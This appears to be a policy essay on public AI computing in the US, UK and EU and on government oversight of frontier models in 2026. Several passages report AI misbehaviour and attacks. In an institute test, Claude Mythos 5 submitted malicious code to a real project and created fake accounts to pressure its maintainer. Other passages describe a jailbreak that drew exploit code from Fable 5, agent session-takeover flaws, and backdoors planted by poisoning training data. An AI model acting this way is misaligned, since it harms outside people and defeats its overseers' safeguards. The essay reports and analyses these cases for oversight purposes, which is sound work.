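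*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved about 350 projects by April 2025. Federal agencies provided resources for 266 projects and industry provided them for 172, with some projects using both. By September 2026 the NSF counted more than 800 research projects.

On 1 September 2026 the NSF announced an operations centre for NAIRR, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award of $35 million over five years pays for a single web portal, training, user support and coordination between suppliers (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*). The NSF's terms, set out in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), bar the operations centre from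 spending the award on buying or running the machines that researchers use. The NSF pays for hardware separately. A new supercomputing facility led by the Texas centre, due to open in fiscal year 2027, costs about $457 million.

Companies' gifts to the pilot were also worth more than the award. The NSF gives dollar values for seven of them, which add up to about $57 million. Nvidia promised $30 million, including $24 million of computing on its cloud service, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. The total excludes gifts without a stated price, such as one million hours on H100 chips from the cloud company Voltage Park, enough to run 114 chips nonstop for a year. But the total probably overstates what the gifts cost the donors, as with companies' contributions to Genesis.

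Gifts are not a dependable source of computing. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause". Nvidia's cloud alone made up more than two-fifths of the $57 million. Researchers may have used up the original gifts, but new applicants could no longer count on them.

The federal machines have changed too. In 2024 CSET estimated that the pilot's machines together equalled about 5,000 H100s. Nearly 90% of that was Summit, an older supercomputer that was due to close that October. Without it, the rest equalled only about 600 H100s. Newer machines had raised the figure to about 1,800 by January 2026, based on the chips that Dahan and colleagues list and their rated speeds for AI work:

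| Chip | Number | Speed compared with an H100 | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and similar | 1,360 | 1 | 1,360 |
| A100 | 904 | 0.32 | 290 |
| A40 | 400 | 0.15 | 60 |
| V100 | 472 | 0.13 | 60 |
| RTX 5000 | 360 | 0.09 | 30 |
| Total | 3,496 | | 1,800 |

The table leaves out a few specialised AI processors. It still overstates what NAIRR can offer, because scientists from other programmes use many of the same machines.

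NAIRR also lacks a secure legal basis. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill that year to establish NAIRR formally, MeriTalk reported, but in September NAIRR still had no permanent status. It therefore depends heavily on the NSF, whose budget the White House wants to cut by more than half.

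### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain concentrated its AI Research Resource (AIRR) in a few large machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol cost £225 million and opened in July 2025 with 5,448 H100-generation Nvidia chips. Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel chips. The minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed in a parliamentary answer that neither had grown by April 2026 (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

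Isambard-AI alone is about three times as powerful as all the American machines in the table combined. But American scientists can also apply to use the Energy Department's much larger supercomputers, so Britain doesn't necessarily have more public computing overall.

The government also spent £36 million to make the Cambridge centre six times as powerful. It promised the extra capacity for spring 2026, according to Government Technology's *£36 million for Cambridge supercomputer*. Researchers got early access to the new machine, Zenith, in August. Each of its nodes has eight AMD chips.

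The larger plan is to spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030, build a national supercomputer in Edinburgh and make AIRR twenty times its 2025 size. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that more than £1 billion of this is for AIRR, whose first stage cost £250 million. The government therefore plans to get twenty times the computing power for about four times the money. If chips give 30% more computing per pound each year, as Berg and Ho assumed for their national project, a pound will buy 3.7 times as much in 2030 as in 2025. Four times the money would then buy about fifteen times the original capacity, but only if the government waited until 2030 to spend it all, which would leave researchers with little new capacity in the meantime.

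More money may close the gap. In June 2026 the UK government announced £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, according to the Malaysian news report *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (Awani, 2026).

British researchers can apply for very different amounts of computing time. The smallest route offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, according to the funding agency UKRI, enough to run fewer than five GPUs continuously. ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research* describes a science call that closed in July 2026 and offered up to 1.4 million hours. That is equivalent to running 160 GPUs for a year, or about 3% of Isambard-AI. Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund can get up to one million hours.

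In its first year, Isambard-AI served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users. The consultancy London Economics, in an evaluation that Salmon summarises, called the speed of AIRR's set-up "remarkable". About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion report estimated the return on Britain's public spending on AI computing at £6 for every £1.

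Most of that return must still be a forecast, because Isambard-AI had been running for little more than a year when the government published the estimate. The users' answers also can't show what they would have done without the free computing time. But the University of Bristol says every call for time on Isambard-AI has attracted more demand than it could meet, so evaluators could compare teams that were narrowly accepted with teams that were narrowly rejected, as they could for Genesis.

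Estimates of future demand are even less certain. Another consultancy, Technopolis, put Britain's current demand for AI computing at 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year and expected it to reach 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of current demand, but 15% of even the lower figure is about 5 billion hours, roughly a hundred times what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Either the demand estimate is far too high or the 15% measures something else, such as users' answers to a survey.

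It is also unclear how much of AIRR goes to safety research. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, but that doesn't show how much it uses. Two of the ten Isambard-AI projects that the University of Bristol describes are safety studies, but the university picked the ten as success stories, so they aren't a reliable guide to the overall share.

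### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

The European Union and national governments pool money to buy supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, so no country has to pay for a machine alone. In 2024 the EU changed the law so that EuroHPC could also set up "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with training and technical help, especially for start-ups and small firms.

EuroHPC had selected 19 AI factories in 16 countries by October 2025. The European Commission put public spending on them and the wider supercomputing programme at about €10 billion for 2021–2027. Part of that money had gone into supercomputers before anyone planned AI factories. The network's most powerful machine, JUPITER, opened in Jülich, Germany, in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's.

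In February 2025 the Commission proposed a much larger kind of site, the "gigafactory", with about 100,000 advanced chips. It wanted to raise €20 billion for up to five of them. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 possible sites. Under its proposal the EU would pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, national governments would pay at least as much, and companies would cover most of the rest.

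The Commission hoped to open the formal competition by the end of 2025, but member states did not adopt the necessary legal change until January 2026. Companies also have to believe that they can sell enough computing time to recover their share of the investment. Joint funding reduces the cost to taxpayers, but the timetable then depends on private investors as well as governments.

The European Court of Auditors examined the EU's earlier AI policy in May 2024, before EuroHPC had chosen any AI factories. It found that the Commission did not properly monitor what its AI investments achieved, and that Europe's gap with the United States in AI investment had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020.

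### Public machines beside one company's chips

CSET noted in 2024 that Meta planned to have more than 350,000 H100s by the end of that year. Running continuously, these would supply 8.4 million GPU hours a day (350,000 × 24). Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs would supply 47.7 million in a year of continuous use (5,448 × 8,760), which Meta's chips could match in less than six days.

| Public machines | H100s or equivalent | GPU hours in a year | Time Meta's chips would need |
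|---|---|---|---|
| Federal machines open to NAIRR | 1,800 | 16 million | 2 days |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 48 million | 6 days |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 210 million | 25 days |

The comparison exaggerates the gap in research computing, because Meta uses many of its chips to run products. But it relies on a plan for 2024, and large companies have bought many more chips since. Even if Britain reaches its target of a twentyfold increase in 2030, AIRR will have only a little over a third of the capacity that Meta planned for 2024.

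### How much computing useful research needs

Critics of public compute are right that these machines are too small to compete with the leading companies. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Isambard-AI, running at 40% of its full speed and with no other users, would need about three and a half months to do the same. The training run would use about 14 million GPU hours, ten times the largest allocation in the July 2026 call.

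Most research needs far less. A University of Manchester team retrained a weather model to map air pollution across Britain in two days on eight chips, or 384 GPU hours. Another project used 50,000 GPU hours to build more than 600 models for financial forecasting. The British languages project has used more than half a million GPU hours, only about 1% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

Some important safety research is also small enough to run on public machines. Geodesic Research, working with the AI Security Institute, trained small models from scratch and varied the stories about AI in their training data. Stories about deceptive AI made the models more deceptive. Stories about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect, even when they made up only 0.1% of the data. In another study, the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that adding about 250 malicious documents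 to a language model's training data could give it a hidden weakness. Model size made little difference to the number needed across the range they tested, although many researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more.

However, results from small models may not hold for the largest ones. Researchers also need a company's permission, as well as chips, to study its best model directly. Public compute therefore helps outsiders check methods and openly available models, but government safety institutes need other arrangements to test models before release.

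Another objection is that the machines soon become outdated. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. A machine that drops in the rankings still runs as fast as before, so this is less serious than it sounds. The closure of Summit was a greater loss because NAIRR lost most of its original federal capacity within its first year. A government that wants lasting capacity has to keep buying machines instead of funding one large project.

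Public schemes also depend on a few chip suppliers. Britain has bought from Nvidia, Intel and AMD. This gives it alternatives if one raises prices or falls behind, but creates extra work for users. Most programs written for Nvidia chips run unchanged on Zenith, but a standard tool for training a model across several nodes does not yet work there. AIRR has avoided Alvey's mistake of buying an untried British computer, but its purchases do less to support British chip makers.

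In the United States, researchers also depend on the companies whose products they may want to criticise. Company representatives sit on the committee that matches projects to machines. A team that asks only for government resources can keep its proposal hidden from them, but then it can't use the computing and models that companies donate.

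## Government safety institutes and powers over new models

The governments of the 1980s funded and tried to direct AI research, but they hardly tried to limit what anyone built or released. When American computer scientists objected to military AI, officials seem never to have answered them directly. In 2023 Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test frontier models (the most capable of their time) for dangerous abilities. In June 2026 the US government went much further and made a company withdraw two models three days after their release.

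### The British and American institutes

The British government put £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's budget is about £66 million a year, roughly what MITI spent each year, in today's prices, on the Fifth Generation project. It employs more than 100 technical staff, some of them from leading AI companies, and has priority access to Britain's public AI computers.

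Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had much less money. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Congress allowed up to $10 million to set it up. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*). CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards but mostly can't enforce them. No law establishes CAISI. The draft Great American AI Act would establish it in law and let the commerce secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

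Neither institute can demand to see a model or forbid its release, so both depend on agreements with companies. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not give the public access to the results and did not cover other frontier developers. More companies joined the American scheme in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida.

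### A British test that reached a real target

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and left it connected to the internet. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

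The institute then investigated why this had happened and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the scenario but changed what they told the model, in some versions stating that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought everything was a simulation, this should have made attacks rarer. It did not, even though when the researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

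Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement is hard to interpret, because a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would produce the same result.

Few outsiders could have run this study, because it required access to the model without its safeguards. But the institute made a serious mistake by giving such a model a way to reach a stranger's project. A government that wants to judge whether companies handle their models safely must be able to handle models safely itself.

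### What companies changed

One of the best-documented effects of the institutes' work came in 2025, when OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker who exploited them could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It might have found them later by itself, but the link between CAISI's work and the fix is much more direct than any that Alvey's evaluators could trace.

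Other effects are less clear. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the British institute, the US government and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic did not specify what it changed as a result. It documented its later changes to Fable 5 in much more detail, but it made them after the Commerce Department used a legal power that CAISI lacks.

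### The June order and the export controls

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up the following procedure:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
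3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Developers take part voluntarily, and Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, according to the online post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

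The procedure applies only to hacking, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. It also gives the main role to security agencies, which only have to consult NIST. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that developers could decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new money.

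Ten days later the government acted under a different law.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group |
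| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards because its users are supposed to be defending computer systems. In a letter dated 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

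The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom Lutnick had not mentioned. It said publicly that one of the models had hundreds of millions of users. The shutdown also weakened allied countries' cyber defences, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

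### How strong was the case against Fable 5?

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

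To test how much this added to what attackers could already do, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same weaknesses. All eight models it tried on the single exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability away from attackers.

Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published its own account. Officials may also have worried less about these few weaknesses than about what a better jailbreak might unlock, since Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at hacking than any other model. The company admits that it probably can't make any model immune to jailbreaks.

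Anthropic nevertheless changed the product. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model produces. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, considered both versions extremely strong. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for government tests, and help write a common industry standard.

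CAISI judged whether the safeguards worked, but it depended on Lutnick's letter for the pressure to change them. The department, in turn, needed CAISI or someone like it, because otherwise it would have had to rely on Anthropic's word that the repair was good enough.

### Licensing without a licensing law

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Twelve days later, OpenAI had permission to release the model generally.

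Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, has made the fullest argument that this amounts to licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that after the government had punished one company, its rivals could not treat a government request as voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is closer to the political right, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day OpenAI limited its release.

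Conner also calls the export controls a stark contradiction of Trump's order, which overstates the legal conflict. Trump had ruled out only licensing based on that part of the order, and Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The choice of law mattered because, as J. Benton Heath explained in Just Security, courts would quickly have stopped a permit system with no plausible statutory basis. The 2018 act gave Lutnick a basis, though in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress described his use of it as a significant new application. Conner's claim about the practical effect is better supported, because OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Still, two cases are not enough to prove that every developer now needs approval.

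Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but have not published it. Two months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain, whose institute gets many of the most capable models from American companies. An American rule could end that access without any decision by the British government.

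On 29 September the White House presented another executive order and an accord with AI companies, and Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

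### Why stopping a model is easier than building one

The events of June support the view that states can restrain AI more easily than they can direct it. Lutnick took two of the world's most capable models off the market in an evening by sending a letter, whereas MITI spent eleven years and about 54 billion yen on a new kind of computer that few people outside the project used.

DARPA's land vehicle failed because it lacked one of the technologies it needed. An official who wants to stop a product can likewise take away just one thing it needs, such as the right to serve customers, without knowing how to build it.

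The advantage disappears when the government wants to keep every developer, not just one company, from releasing a model with a certain ability. Suppose that five developers can each build a model with a certain hacking skill, and that the government has an independent 70% chance of holding back each one. Its chance of holding back all five is only about 17%, as with the five technologies in the land vehicle example. The government also cannot hold back some foreign developers, such as Moonshot AI, which can release a model in China without Lutnick's permission.

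Open-weight models are even harder to restrain. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone can download and keep them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the chain, because developers have no control over the weights once they are published. According to Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow legal path to regulating such models.

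Restricting a model also causes losses that are easy to overlook, because nobody can count the useful things people would have done with it in the weeks when it was unavailable. The losses from a failed research programme are easier to see because it leaves accounts. A ban by itself doesn't make a model safe either. Fable 5's safeguards changed because Anthropic's engineers wrote a better classifier, which officials could press for but probably could not have produced.

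### Knowledge, access and the charge of capture

Officials who want to restrain frontier models depend on companies for technical knowledge, as the officials behind Alvey did. Developers know the most about what their models can do, and they own the models the institutes want to test. In June the government seems to have learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and develops its own models.

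In September a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate to require independent audits. They wrote in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that when access is voluntary, companies decide how much to give.

Critics warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. They fear two forms of it, which call for opposite remedies. Some opponents of regulation fear that large companies want strict rules because small rivals can't afford to follow them. A hypothetical $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half the revenue of one with $10 million. Safety campaigners fear instead that companies will write weak rules for themselves.

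There is some evidence for the campaigners' version. Anthropic worked closely with at least four government offices while they developed the approach in Trump's June order. After the withdrawal it began to draft, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would measure:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
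- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

These are sensible measures. But Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak would get a low score under the first one, so Anthropic is helping to write a standard under which its model would probably have stayed on sale.

In June Anthropic wrote that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. In October Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the main bill before the House and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop.

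The government withdrew Anthropic's flagship product after working closely with the company for weeks, which is good evidence against capture by Anthropic in particular but doesn't rule out favours to other companies. A better reply to the charge of capture is that regulators in any technical field have to learn from the industry, and the danger is having no other source of knowledge. On this view, the remedy is to give the state its own experts and tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a rule requiring tests before release would bind companies only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

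The British institute comes closest to this approach. Its study of Mythos 5 reported an uncomfortable result about a company whose cooperation it depends on, but the institute still needed that company to provide the model.

### Restraint without published criteria

Trump's administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when Lutnick sent his letter. The company had tried to negotiate conditions on the military's use of its models, and since February the Defense Department had been fighting in court to label it a "supply chain risk". The dispute doesn't prove that the June action was a punishment, and Conner accepts that another administration might have done the same for legitimate reasons. But outsiders can't tell whether an action like this is a security measure or a reprisal when officials don't explain it.

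Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because a developer learns the standard only after breaking it. Even with the partial release of 26 June, Lutnick kept the right to change the requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

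Secret criteria also invite favouritism. Officials help choose the trusted partners who get a new model early, and Conner points out that before an election they could secretly include one political party's national committee and leave out the other's. The James Madison Institute fears that an administration able to block a company's revenue could demand concessions unrelated to safety, and eventually influence the answers models give users. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but nobody outside government could easily detect either one.

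Governments have good reason to keep the questions in a hacking test secret, because publishing them would show attackers what officials worry about and let developers train their models to pass. That doesn't justify hiding what the test covers, the pass mark or how to appeal, all of which examination boards publish. Urgency is a better excuse for secrecy. If officials had believed that a dangerous jailbreak was spreading, they could reasonably have acted first and explained later. But they lifted the controls after 18 days and still have not published an explanation.

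### The bills before Congress

Congress could answer some of these complaints by writing the powers into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
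|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet standards set by the government | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's present practice into a formal licensing system. The SAFE AI Act would do the most to give the state its own knowledge of models, because officials would test them before a company used them, even internally. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models did unintended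 things that affected third parties. CAISI would need far more staff for all this than its present budget can pay for.

The politics of the FRONTIER Act changed quickly. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that this version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's revision drops this provision, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Of the three current bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

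None of them is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of it would take 18 months to come into force. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, so during those 18 months the government could stop a release before most of the new standards and tests were in place.
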